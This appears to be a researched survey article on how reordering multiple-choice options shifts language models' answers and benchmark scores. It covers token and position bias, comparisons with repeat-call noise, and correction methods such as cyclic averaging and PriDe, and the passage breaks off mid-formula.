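# How the order of answer options affects language models on multiple-choice questions

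## How much does reordering the options change a model's answers?

Researchers often test large language models with multiple-choice questions because a computer can mark the answers, but a model may choose a different answer when the same options appear in a different order. In 2023, reordering the options could change a well-known model's score on a standard test by more than ten points. Small models are still very sensitive to order, while the strongest models of 2026 are much less so, at least in English. For some of the strongest models, the effect is hard to distinguish from the variation that comes from asking the same question twice.

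### The format

A multiple-choice prompt gives the model a question, a list of options and usually a cue such as "Answer:" at the end. Each option has a label, the symbol in front of it (A, B, C or D), and a content, the text behind the label. To reorder the options, a tester normally leaves the labels in alphabetical order and moves the contents among them. The correct content stays correct wherever it lands, so a model that goes by content should pick the same content every time. (Questions with an option like "both A and B" are an exception.)

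*Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2024) gives an example in which GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, changed its answer to a question about everyday knowledge when the options were reordered. The question was "Where would I not want a fox?", and the options, from A to E, were hen house, English hunt, mountains, outside bedroom window and England. GPT-4 correctly chose the hen house. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka then rearranged options A, C and E so that the hen house came last, and GPT-4 chose "outside bedroom window", which had stayed at D.

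Testers read a model's answer in one of two ways. The first-token readout uses the probabilities that a model assigns, before it writes anything, to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The option label with the highest probability is taken as the answer. This method requires access to the probabilities, which commercial services do not always give. Testers can instead let the model write a reply and look for the label in the text.

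*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) includes an example that uses the first-token readout. Phi-3-mini, a small open model, was asked what type of energy a radiator gives off, with "heat" at A and three wrong options below it. The list was then rotated through its four cyclic orderings, so that every option stood once in every place. The model answered A all four times, so it was right once and wrong three times. The wrong answers were fairly close, with "heat" given probabilities of 0.44, 0.44 and 0.32, against 0.56, 0.56 and 0.68 for the option at A.

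The prompt also varies between studies. A zero-shot prompt contains only the question, while a few-shot prompt puts solved examples before it (five in a five-shot prompt). Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to write out its reasoning before it answers, sometimes with only the words "Let's think step by step". Thinking models, also called reasoning models, learn in training to do this without being asked, often at great length.

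### The best and the worst order

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka measured how far the order of the options could raise or lower a model's score. They tested GPT-4, the older InstructGPT, and Llama-2-13b, an open model from Meta, using zero-shot prompts and questions from five benchmarks. CommonsenseQA, the source of the fox question, has five options per question. Three subjects from MMLU, a widely used exam covering 57 subjects, have four, and a set of logical deduction puzzles has three. Using the correct answers, the researchers chose the order that helped the model most on each question, and then the order that hurt it most. The oracle gap is the difference between the two resulting accuracies.

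The smallest gap between the best and worst orders was 13.1 percentage points, for GPT-4 on logical deduction. It scored 92.3% in the original order, 84.2% in the worst orders and 97.3% in the best. GPT-4's other gaps were 22.9 points on CommonsenseQA, 24.8 on professional law, 41.8 on high school chemistry and 53 on abstract algebra. InstructGPT's gaps ranged from 43.1 to 74.1 points. The largest gap was 85 points, for Llama-2-13b on abstract algebra. It scored 32% in the original order, 0% in the worst orders and 85% in the best. The preprint, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), under the same title, gave a range of 13% to 75%. It covered only the two OpenAI models, and adding Llama-2 raised the upper figure. Adding solved examples to the prompt did not close the gaps.

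The oracle gap is the share of questions that a model gets right in at least one order and wrong in at least one other. Shuffling the options of a test will not change the score by 85 points, because the best order differs from question to question and finding it requires the answer key.

A model that always answers A has an oracle gap of 100 points, because it gets every question right when the correct option is at A and every question wrong when it is anywhere else. Yet on a four-option test in random order, it scores about 25% after every reshuffle. A model that guesses at random has a gap nearly as large. Four options have 24 possible orders, and a model that guesses afresh in each has a 99.9% chance of choosing the right option at least once and almost no chance of choosing it every time. Llama-2-13b scored 32% on abstract algebra, not far above guessing, so its 85-point gap reflects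 its weak algebra more than any special sensitivity to order. GPT-4's 13.1-point gap is more troubling because it mostly solved the puzzles it was tested on. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suspected that order changes a model's answer mainly when it is unsure between its top two or three options.

### Moving the correct option to one place

A second measurement is closer to what can happen to a real test score. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, ran MMLU four times, with the correct option of every question moved to A, then B, then C, then D. The placement range is the highest of the four accuracies minus the lowest. The same rule applies to every question, so nobody picks a convenient order for each one. The model that always answers A still has a range of 100 points, but the random guesser now has a range of about zero, because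 its answers favour no position.

| Model (zero-shot MMLU, % correct) | Original order | Correct option at A | at B | at C | at D | Placement range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama-30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 | 27.0 |
| vicuna-v1.3-33B | 57.0 | 59.5 | 58.6 | 65.8 | 44.8 | 21.0 |
| falcon-40B | 51.8 | 46.3 | 45.2 | 64.8 | 47.9 | 19.6 |
| falcon-inst-40B | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 | 30.8 |
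| llama-2-70B | 64.0 | 61.5 | 68.6 | 64.1 | 62.0 | 7.1 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 | 13.3 |

llama-30B scores fourteen points below gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, when the options are in their original order, but about three points above it when the correct option is always at A. The best position for the correct option varied among the six models. llama-30B scored highest with it at A, and falcon-inst-40B with it at D. Whether such a model is biased towards the letter or towards the position in the list is disputed.

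Three years later, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the test on newer models. They asked each of the 14,042 MMLU questions four times, with the correct option in a different place each time, for a total of 56,168 prompts per run. They tested eight models, from Qwen3-1.7B, with 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to DeepSeek-V4, with 1.6 trillion, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, whose size is not public. All eight ran with any thinking mode off.

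| Placement range on English MMLU (points) | Zero-shot | Five-shot | Zero-shot, chain of thought | Five-shot, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
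| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

The fairest comparison across the years is between gpt-3.5-turbo and GPT-5.2. Both come from OpenAI, both answered in text without examples or written reasoning, and the range fell from 13.3 points to 3.6. The open models are harder to compare, because Zheng and colleagues used the first-token readout for them and Li and colleagues read the generated answer. Some of the improvement follows from higher accuracy, since a model that scores 90% in its worst placement cannot have a range above ten points. *A, B, C, or Stable?*, a 2026 study whose models include GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, found that order sensitivity can also fall without a matching gain in accuracy.

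Li and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that larger models are much less affected. Qwen3-1.7B is clearly the worst, losing 56.9 points in the five-shot setting when the correct option moved from A to B. Above that size, the effect does not shrink steadily. In the plain zero-shot setting, Qwen3-235B's scores have nearly twice the range of Qwen3-8B's, and DeepSeek-V4's have five times the range of its predecessor's. Solved examples can also widen the range, as they did for DeepSeek-V3.2, from 1.6 points to 10.1. One possible reason is that the correct labels in the examples were unevenly spread and the models picked up the pattern.

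Chain-of-thought prompting has the more dependable effect. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the zero-shot range of six of the eight models, and DeepSeek-V4's fell from 8.1 points to 1.5. This is a change from 2023, when Zheng and colleagues tried the same instruction on gpt-3.5-turbo and got little from it. For each label, they calculated the share of questions the model got right when that label held the correct answer, then took the standard deviation of those shares. It went from 5.5 to 4.5 on MMLU and from 3.3 to 3.4 on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. The method still doesn't help every model. GPT-5.2's range stayed at 3.6 points with chain of thought and rose to 8.1 when the prompt also included worked examples of reasoning.

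The English results do not carry over to other languages. Li and colleagues tested Chinese, Arabic, Japanese and Spanish with 1,425 questions per language and the zero-shot chain-of-thought prompt. GPT-5.2's range was 4.1 points in Spanish, 6.0 in both Arabic and Japanese, and 20.8 in Chinese. Qwen3-32B's range was 2.9 points in English but 29.5 in Arabic. DeepSeek-V4's stayed between 1.6 and 3.4 in all four languages. With 1,425 questions, a score near 80% has a standard error of about one point, so DeepSeek-V4's ranges could be mostly chance, but GPT-5.2's 20.8 points in Chinese cannot be. That result is still one outlier for one model under one prompt, and someone should rerun the test before drawing conclusions about GPT-5.2 in Chinese.

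### Reordering compared with asking again

Many chatbots give varying answers to the same prompt, and a study that doesn't account for this will overstate the effect of option order. For example, in *The Order Effect*, Guan, Roosta and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4o mini about a son who builds Lego castles from instructions and a daughter who designs Lego gardens, then asked which child was smarter. The model chose whichever child was listed first. This may reflect order sensitivity, but two calls aren't enough to tell, because the model might also have changed its answer if the order had stayed the same.

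Ok and colleagues ran the missing control on three recent OpenAI models. They asked each model 535 questions from five MMLU subjects, with the options in each of the four cyclic orderings, and requested a one-letter reply. For the control, they then asked every question a second time in its original order. Comparing pairs of calls gives a rate of disagreement between different orders and a rate between identical prompts.

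| Model | Answers that differ after reordering | Answers that differ on a plain repeat |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-6.1-sol | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| gpt-6-luna | 21.0% | 16.8% |

Reordering the options changed gpt-6.1-sol's answers no more often than repeating the question in the same order did. gpt-5.6-terra also showed no clear difference at this sample size. Only gpt-6-luna changed its answer clearly more often after reordering, by about four percentage points, and most of its instability appeared even without reordering. This control matters when interpreting other studies, because gpt-6-luna gave more than one answer on 34.2% of the questions across all four orderings, which would have looked like severe order sensitivity without the repeat calls.

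The test is small, covers only one company's models, and asks for a one-letter reply, which leaves no room for written reasoning. The open models in the same paper are far more like those of 2023 in their sensitivity to option order. Across dozens of open models, none above 72 billion parameters, Ok and colleagues found an average placement range of 16.7 points on benchmarks with four or ten options. They used the first-token readout, which involves no random sampling, so noise between repeated calls cannot explain that figure.

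### Are thinking models immune?

Li and colleagues make a stronger claim, that models that reason at length before answering are "nearly immune" to position bias. They tested two such models on multiple-choice questions, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4 in thinking mode, and present the results in a graph without printed numbers. With a chain-of-thought prompt, DeepSeek-V4 already had little bias left to remove, and its accuracy dropped in thinking mode. Thinking visibly reduced the bias only in DeepSeek-V3.2, which is reasonable evidence about that model but weak evidence about reasoning models in general.

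*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested eight reasoning models on 1,037 five-option questions from past law school admission tests, once with the options in their original order and once after a random shuffle. GPT-5's accuracy went from 98.8% to 98.7%, Claude Opus 4's from 97.9% to 98.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 98.6% to 98.5%. Gains and losses can cancel out in overall scores, so the number of questions that switched between right and wrong is more informative. For GPT-5 it was five. For QwQ-32B, an open model from Alibaba, it was 64, split evenly between gains and losses. Two small models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning switched on 25 to 30% of the questions, again about equally in both directions.

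Much of that last figure is probably the same noise seen in the repeat test, where Ku asked each question five times in an unchanged order and the smaller of the two imitators gave five identical answers only 35% of the time. The large models have the opposite problem. GPT-5, at 98.8%, misses only about a dozen questions, and order can have little effect on a model that is almost always sure of the answer. A single random shuffle is also a weak test because it spreads the correct options over all five positions, so a preference for one position largely averages out, as it does for the model that always answers A. Ku did check whether the models chose some letters more often than others and found no significant difference. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro date from 2025, and their results may not apply to their successors.

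Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation is All You Need*, tested 20 open reasoning models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and averaged 64 attempts per question. They reported that changing the order or labels of the options mostly moved scores by more than five percentage points, but this figure combines two experiments. In one, the correct option stayed first while the labels went out of sequence (B, A, C, D, for instance), and scores moved by 5.0 to 16.0 points. Few real tests label their options like that. In the other, which is the ordinary placement test, the labels kept their usual sequence and the correct option moved from A to B, C or D. Scores then moved by 1.1 to 12.4 points, and by more than five for 12 of the 20 models.

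Those 12 models are mostly smaller than the rest. Of the seven models with 14 billion parameters or more, only DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (6.1) and Skywork-OR1-32B-Preview (5.3) moved by more than five points. Repeat runs of the same configuration differed by at most 0.7 points, so the swings are not sampling noise. The models all did best with the correct option at A. Some open-source testing software puts it there by default, and therefore reports their highest scores.

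Two models were tested in both studies. After a random shuffle, the LSAT score of a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 went from 56.7% to 57.5%, while changing the position of the correct option moved its GPQA Diamond score by 5.5 points. QwQ-32B scored 93.2% on the LSAT questions both before and after the shuffle, and changing the position of the correct option moved its GPQA Diamond score by 3.4 points. The two studies used different questions, so the results aren't directly comparable, but we would expect this pattern if random shuffling hides a preference for certain positions that fixed placement reveals. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the one Li and colleagues make. Large reasoning models have stable scores on questions they nearly always get right, but small models are still affected by option order, even when they reason at length. These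 studies have not yet tested any of the largest models on GPQA Diamond with the correct option in fixed positions, which is where any remaining weakness would be easiest to see.

Small models are still widely used, and developers now build some of them, called decision models, specifically to choose from a list. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) tested five decision models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options, and found that shuffling the options changed between 31.4% and 54.9% of their answers. All five models return the same answer when a request is repeated, so these changes came from the order and not from random variation. *Maya a1* (2026) reports that reordering changed 25.8% of answers on 951 questions for a decision model that does not generate its answer word by word. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026) found that order matters more when the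 list is longer or the model must make several choices in a row. Part of the reason may be that the model is less certain of its answer. As the list grew from 2 options to 20, the share of questions on which Gemma 4 12B, a small open model from Google, gave its top option a probability below 0.9 rose from 7% to 29%.

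## Does the model prefer a letter or a place in the list?

A model that always answers A may favour the letter A or whichever option comes first. Placement tests cannot distinguish the two if the labels stay in alphabetical order, because A is then always first and D always last. This limitation applies to the tests from 2023 and to the 2026 tests of GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4 by Li and colleagues. In experiments that do separate letter from place, some models favour a letter wherever it appears, some seem to favour a place, and some do a bit of both.

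Selection bias is a model's tendency to choose certain labels regardless of the answers attached to them. Token bias is the part caused by a preference for the label itself, and position bias is the part caused by a preference for a place in the list, such as first or last. The two founding studies, both from 2023, reached different conclusions about which matters more.

### Uncertainty and position

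Pezeshkpour and Hruschka conjectured that option order matters because a position bias influences the model's choice when it is unsure of the answer, and that the favoured position can differ from question to question.

The researchers had no direct measure of confidence for GPT-4 and InstructGPT, so they looked for indirect signs of uncertainty. The oracle gap was larger on benchmarks where the models made more mistakes. More than 60% of the questions on which order changed GPT-4's answer were also sensitive for InstructGPT, which suggests that the questions themselves were hard to decide. The researchers also asked the models whether more than one option could be a highly probable answer, and the models answered yes for over 94% of the sensitive questions. That figure would be more informative alongside the rate for questions whose answers did not change, since a model may answer yes for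 almost any question. Ok and colleagues provided better evidence for the role of uncertainty in 2026. They found that changes in a model's answer track its uncertainty, while the direction of the bias tracks its preference among labels.

The evidence for position bias is more mixed. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka asked the models to rank the options, then kept only the top two or three, in their original order. GPT-4's accuracy on CommonsenseQA was 84.3% with all five options, 85.1% with three and 84.2% with two. Most other scores also changed little, although some fell by six or seven points in chemistry and abstract algebra when only two options remained. The stable scores show that the lower-ranked options had little effect on accuracy. The researchers took this as a sign of position bias, but a model without position bias would also keep its score after losing options it was unlikely to choose.

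Moving the model's top two choices around was a more direct test. Their order mattered most when one was first in the list and the other last, and least when they were side by side near the top. With five options, GPT-4 was most likely to choose its favourite when the favourite was at A and the runner-up at E, while the reverse was true for InstructGPT. On CommonsenseQA, putting the two at opposite ends reproduced 62.9% of GPT-4's oracle gap, and putting them side by side reproduced 22.7%. But on high school chemistry the figures were 21.5% and 22.9%, so the pattern does not always hold. The first option was also still labelled A and the last E, so a preference for those letters could have produced the same results.

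### Shuffling the labels and removing them

Zheng and colleagues pointed out that labels and places had to be separated before anyone could blame either. They first needed a measure of selection bias. Counting how often a model chooses each letter can mislead, because a test may simply have more correct answers at C. They instead used RStd, the same standard deviation by which they judged chain-of-thought prompting:

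RStd = √{[(r_A − r̄)² + (r_B − r̄)² + (r_C − r̄)² + (r_D − r̄)²] / 4}

Here r_A is the share of questions the model gets right when the correct option is at A, and r̄ is the average of the four shares. If the letter makes no difference, RStd is zero. A model that gets 70% right when the answer is at A, 60% at B and C, and 50% at D has an RStd of 7.1.

Zheng and colleagues then ran two experiments. In one, they shuffled the labels, so that a list might run B, D, A, C from top to bottom and each label appeared in every place across the questions. A preference for the first place would then help all the labels about equally and barely affect RStd, while a preference for the letter A would still raise it. In the other, they removed the labels and asked the model to answer with the option's text, so any remaining bias should come from the option's place in the list.

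| gpt-3.5-turbo, zero-shot | RStd, MMLU | Accuracy, MMLU | RStd, ARC-Challenge | Accuracy, ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual labels | 5.5 | 67.2% | 3.3 | 84.3% |
| Labels shuffled | 5.1 | 63.9% | 3.7 | 80.3% |
| Labels removed | 1.0 | 66.7% | 0.6 | 84.9% |

Changing which letter labeled each place in the list hardly changed the bias, but removing the letters eliminated most of it. Zheng and colleagues concluded that token bias, a preference for particular option labels, was a primary cause. Using other symbols as labels did not reliably reduce the bias. On MMLU, RStd, a measure of the bias, was 3.8 with the digits 1 to 4 and 6.8 with lower-case letters.

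Results for the open models were less tidy. Removing the labels left only a marginal bias in llama-13B and vicuna-v1.3-7B, but llama-30B, vicuna-v1.3-33B and falcon-40B kept a pronounced one, though smaller than before. In Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B, the bias grew slightly on MMLU and ARC-Challenge and shrank on CommonsenseQA. Zheng and colleagues suggest that token bias and position bias may partly cancel out in these two models, in which case removing one would expose the other. They concluded that position bias exists but is "quite irregular" and depends on the model and the task. (PriDe, their correction method, removes both biases together, so it does not depend on this diagnosis.)

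The cause of token bias is also unclear. Models from the same family, trained on the same data, were not biased toward the same letter. This counts against the obvious explanation that some letters are the correct answer more often in the training data.

### Reading a letter or reading the text

The weak point of the experiment is that removing the labels also changes how the tester reads the answer. gpt-3.5-turbo replied with a letter when the options had labels, but had to write out the whole option when they didn't. The change was greater for the open models. Zheng and colleagues used the first-token readout for labeled options. For unlabeled ones, they calculated the probability the model gave to the text of each option, adjusted for length, and took the option with the highest. They blamed this new readout for a loss of accuracy in most of the open models, and it could have affected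 the bias as well.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, showed that a model's measured answer can depend on how it is read, even when the options keep their labels. They told four small chat models to reply with a single letter, then compared the answer read from the first token with the choice in the model's written reply. The two disagreed on 10.2% of questions for Mistral-7B, 35.3% for Llama-2-13B, 51.4% for Llama-2-7B and 56.8% for Gemma-7B. One reason is that many replies do not start with the letter. If a model opens with "Sure!", its first token is a poor guide to its answer. Reading the answer from a later token made the results only slightly steadier for the Llama and Gemma models.

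The researchers also shuffled the options and used entropy to measure how much each model's answers varied. Entropy is 0 if the model always chooses the same content and 2 if it spreads its choices evenly over four options.

| Entropy of answers after shuffling the options | First-token readout | Written answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.04 | 0.68 |
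| Llama-2-13B | 0.96 | 0.62 |

Written answers changed less with option order for every model except Mistral-7B, which usually started its answer with the letter. So some of the order sensitivity found in small chat models came from how testers read the answer. This cannot explain gpt-3.5-turbo's RStd of 5.5, because Zheng and colleagues took that model's answers from the text it generated.

Choosing a letter could still produce a different amount of bias than writing out an option. In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) varied the labels and the form of the answer independently. They gave 13 open models 1,000 questions made of random words, each with an arbitrary "correct" option, so guessing would score about 25%. The prompt included five solved examples. When the researchers put the correct option in the same place in the examples and the test question, a model could score well by copying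 the pattern, and some scored over 95%.

Replacing the letters with identical dashes, while still asking for a letter, lowered the scores somewhat. Keeping the letters but asking for the full text of the option lowered them more; six of the 13 models fell to near chance, and eight did when both changes were made. Copying a pattern from examples differs from having a standing preference for A, and Zheng and colleagues' main experiments used no examples. Still, the result makes it likely that some of the drop from 5.5 to 1.0 came from the form of the answer rather than the missing letters.

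Order can also matter when the options have no labels. *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models via Shared Positions* (2026) compared three set-ups on 191 questions about images, using LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model that takes both images and text as input. Two set-ups labelled the options with letters, with one scoring the letter and the other scoring the content. The third had no letters and scored the content. The version without letters gave the best results, but reordering the options still changed the model's answers. Qwen and InternVL models showed the same pattern.

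Labels may even limit position bias. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that models writing multiple-choice questions put the correct answer first more often when they wrote the options without labels. Writing questions is a different task from answering them, but this finding is a reason not to assume that labels only add bias.

### Moving the labels and watching the preference

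A cleaner test moves the labels to new places in the list and checks whether the model still prefers the same letter. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one behind the 2026 placement tests, came close to this in *Can multiple-choice questions really be useful in detecting the abilities of LLMs?* They kept the correct option at D and swapped the first two options together with their labels, so the list ran B, A, C, D. They then looked at the model's wrong answers.

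On Chinese questions about maternity and infant care, option B accounted for 33% of GPT-3.5-turbo's wrong answers when it came second and 83% when it came first. On Chinese school and professional exam questions, its share rose from 35% to 75%. The letter and content were the same in both orders, so the place must have mattered. But on simple mathematics questions, B accounted for about 60% of the wrong answers in either place. The model also didn't favor A to a similar degree when A came first. It may have chosen B more often in first place because a list that starts with B is unusual.

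Atabuzzaman, Asgarov and Thomas (2025), in *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models*, had three models match pictures, of birds for example, to written descriptions labelled either A, B, C, D or D, C, B, A from top to bottom. All three chose the letters fairly evenly when the wrong options were obviously wrong. When the wrong options described very similar species, LLaVA-v1.5-13B showed token bias, choosing A nearly three times as often as it should have whether A was at the top or the bottom. Qwen2.5-VL-3B was harder to classify, because it leaned slightly towards A on easier questions even when A came last, but chose D far too often on hard ones when D came first. InternVL2.5-8B leaned only slightly towards A. The biases grew with difficulty, as Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's conjecture would predict, but LLaVA's preference was for a letter rather than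 a place.

*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for position bias in a recent large model. Ovcharov hid the questions from an official exam for Ukrainian judges and showed models only the four options for each. Any habit a model has is easier to see when it has much less information. Ovcharov then moved the correct option to each of the four places in turn. If a model's choices did not depend on what the options said, its accuracy with the correct option in a given place would equal the rate at which it chose that place, so its four accuracies would add up to 1.

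Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracies added up to 1.43, so it used some information from the options. It also strongly preferred the last option, which it chose 45% of the time, compared with 8% for the first. Its accuracy ranged from 12.2% when the correct option was at A to 65.0% when it was at D. GPT-5.6's accuracies added up to 2.01 and differed by only 8.5 points, so it used more information from the options and had almost no preference for a place.

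Ovcharov also replaced the Latin letters with Cyrillic letters and then with digits. Sonnet 4.6 chose the first option 9.2% of the time with Latin letters, 9.8% with Cyrillic ones and 9.0% with digits, which suggests that it was not avoiding the token "A". Its preference for the last option varied more, at 41.5%, 47.7% and 31.0% respectively. Ovcharov concluded that the bias was mainly positional and depended less on the tokens, roughly the opposite of what Zheng and colleagues had found for gpt-3.5-turbo.

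However, this test can't distinguish a model that avoids the first place in the list from one that avoids the first symbol of any familiar series, because each set of labels stayed in its usual order. Shuffling the labels would separate the two. The relabelling figures also come from 400 items shown without their questions, and the tendency may be weaker when the questions are included.

Models can favour early places when the list is long. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (Lee and Son, 2026) tested whether models could find the one misspelt or wrongly spaced Korean sentence among 100. In the harder version, 64% of EXAONE-4.0-32B's answers and 71% of HyperCLOVAX-Think's came from the first 20 places, compared with 14% to 16% for two Gemini models. Each place always had the same number, so the test can't fully separate a preference for places from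 a preference for labels, but a preference spread over 20 different numbers looks more like position bias than a preference for one token.

### Choosing an option, then finding its letter

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, looked for the choice inside Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using easy science questions and a task where the prompt had already given the answer. They trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a piece of information from a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes each token). A probe could already predict which option the model would choose just after the last option, before the cue to answer.

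Wong and colleagues tested whether this signal stood for a letter or an option by shuffling the labels, leaving the contents in place and using the same probes again. Just after the list, the probes could still find the place of the winning content but not its new letter. Close to the point where the model answers, the reverse was true. The researchers infer that the model first chooses an option and then works out which letter belongs to it.

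They also tried to change the answer by taking the part of the activations that the probe reads in one run and copying it into another run. This had almost no effect at the end of the list but a strong effect at the last token before the answer. The early signal at the end of the list predicts the model's choice, but the experiment does not show that it causes the choice.

If the two-stage account is right, position bias could affect the choice of an option, and token bias could affect the step from option to letter. This might also be why asking for the full text of an option reduces bias, since the model no longer has to produce a letter. But Wong and colleagues did not measure either bias, and they studied only two small models on mostly easy questions. After they shuffled the labels, Llama's activations at the label tokens still mainly followed the order of places in the list, while Qwen3-8B's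 mixed that order with alphabetical order. Finding where the bias enters would require repeating the experiments on questions where reordering the options changes the model's answer.

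## How can the bias be corrected, and what does each method leave behind?

Asking a question with its options in several orders and combining the answers removes most of the bias, but it multiplies the computation and makes some answers consistently wrong. PriDe, which Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures a model's preference for each label on a few questions and then removes that preference from its answers to the rest. This takes little extra computation, but answers still change with the order about as often as before.

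### Averaging over orderings

Zheng and colleagues averaged the probability the model gave each option's content over several orderings, then chose the content with the highest average. If a model is biased toward the label A, every option benefits equally when each is placed at A in turn. Averaging therefore cancels both letter bias and position bias.

A list of n options has n! possible orderings, so averaging over all of them takes 24 runs of the model for a four-option question and 120 for a five-option one. Zheng and colleagues did not do this for the five-option CommonsenseQA because of the computation required. Averaging over only the cyclic orderings takes n runs and still pairs each option's content with each label once.

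Zheng and colleagues tested cyclic averaging on 20 models. On zero-shot MMLU, it lowered RStd, the spread in accuracy across labels, by an average of 8.7 points and raised accuracy by an average of 4.9 points. For gpt-3.5-turbo, RStd fell from 5.5 to 1.1 and accuracy rose from 67.2% to 69.8%. They suggest that accuracy rises because averaging works a little like combining the answers of several different models. But the method needs four runs per question, which takes a lot of computation on a test with thousands of questions.

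### PriDe

PriDe starts from the assumption that a label's probability is the product of two things:

P(label i) = prior(i) × belief(content behind label i) / Z

The prior is the model's standing preference for the label, and the belief is the probability the model would give the content if labels had no influence. Z is the number that makes the probabilities in a given ordering add up to 1. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

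log P(label i) = log prior(i) + log belief(content behind label i) − log Z

Now average this over the cyclic orderings. Each content stands behind label i exactly once, so the belief term becomes the average over all the contents, which is the same for A as for B, C or D. The Z term is also the same for every label. Only the prior still differs between labels:

average of log P(label i) = log prior(i) + constant

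Undoing the logarithm gives the geometric mean of each label's probabilities. Scaling those means to add up to 1 removes the constant and leaves the prior. None of these steps needs the answer key.

Suppose a model answering a two-option question has a prior of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. Without the prior, it would assign probabilities of 0.45 to option 1 and 0.55 to option 2, and so choose option 2.

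| | Product for A | Product for B | P(A) | P(B) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 at A, option 2 at B | 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27 | 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.22 | 0.551 | 0.449 | A (option 1) |
| Option 2 at A, option 1 at B | 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.33 | 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.18 | 0.647 | 0.353 | A (option 2) |

The model answers A in both orders. The geometric mean of the two probabilities for A, 0.551 and 0.647, is 0.597, and the geometric mean of the two for B, 0.449 and 0.353, is 0.398. Scaled to add up to 1, these means give the prior, 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. Dividing the first row by the prior gives 0.551 / 0.6 = 0.918 for option 1 and 0.449 / 0.4 = 1.122 for option 2, which scale to 0.45 and 0.55. The second row gives the same values for each option, so the corrected answer is option 2 in either order.

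PriDe takes fewer runs than plain averaging because it reuses the prior. Zheng and colleagues ran the cyclic orderings on a random 5% of the questions and averaged the priors they found. They asked the other 95% only once and divided the model's answer probabilities by that average. With four options, this takes an average of 1.15 runs per question instead of 4. The questions used to estimate the prior get answers averaged over the orderings, so using more of them brings PriDe closer to plain averaging.

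| ARC-Challenge, zero-shot, mean of 20 models | Runs per question | Change in RStd | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PriDe, prior from 5% of questions | 1.15 | −5.6 | +1.3 |
| PriDe, prior from 40% | 2.2 | −7.3 | +2.9 |
| PriDe, prior from 80% | 3.4 | −8.5 | +4.9 |
| Cyclic averaging on every question | 4 | −8.6 | +5.7 |

The version that used the least compute achieved about two-thirds of the reduction in RStd but less than a quarter of the gain in accuracy. PriDe mostly changes low-confidence answers, usually to the option the model ranked second, and many of those changes don't help. On MMLU, it changed 11.8% of llama-30B's answers. Of these changes, 31% turned a wrong answer into a right one, 25% turned a right answer into a wrong one, and the rest replaced one wrong answer with another.

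### Where PriDe's assumptions fail

The derivation requires that neither the prior nor the belief depends on the order of the options. If that were true, and each question had its own exact prior, the corrected answer to each question would be the same in every order. PriDe instead applies one average prior to all the remaining questions, which can overcorrect a model that already had little bias. On MMLU, the 5% version raised llama-2-70B's RStd from 4.1 to 5.7.

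The prior carries over fairly well between questions. Zheng and colleagues got similar estimates from 2% of the questions and from 20%. They also estimated the prior on one subject area and applied it to another, using ARC-Challenge and four areas of MMLU. The bias still fell, but accuracy could drop slightly when the areas were far apart, such as when a prior estimated on the humanities was applied to ARC. They recommend estimating the prior again when the subject matter changes, which takes little computation.

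The bias is harder to correct in models that don't expose their probabilities. For gpt-3.5-turbo, Zheng and colleagues had to sample 100 answers and estimate the probabilities from the share that went to each letter. Asking the question in a handful of orders and taking a vote requires fewer queries.

### How often answers change, and where they land

Ok and colleagues showed in October 2026 that a single bias score can hide what a correction has done. They tested 41 open models on 12 benchmarks with the first-token readout, asking every question in all its cyclic orderings. They then calculated the share of all answers that fell on each label and the standard deviation of those shares. This score is exactly the product of two quantities:

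standard deviation of label shares = flip rate × positional skew

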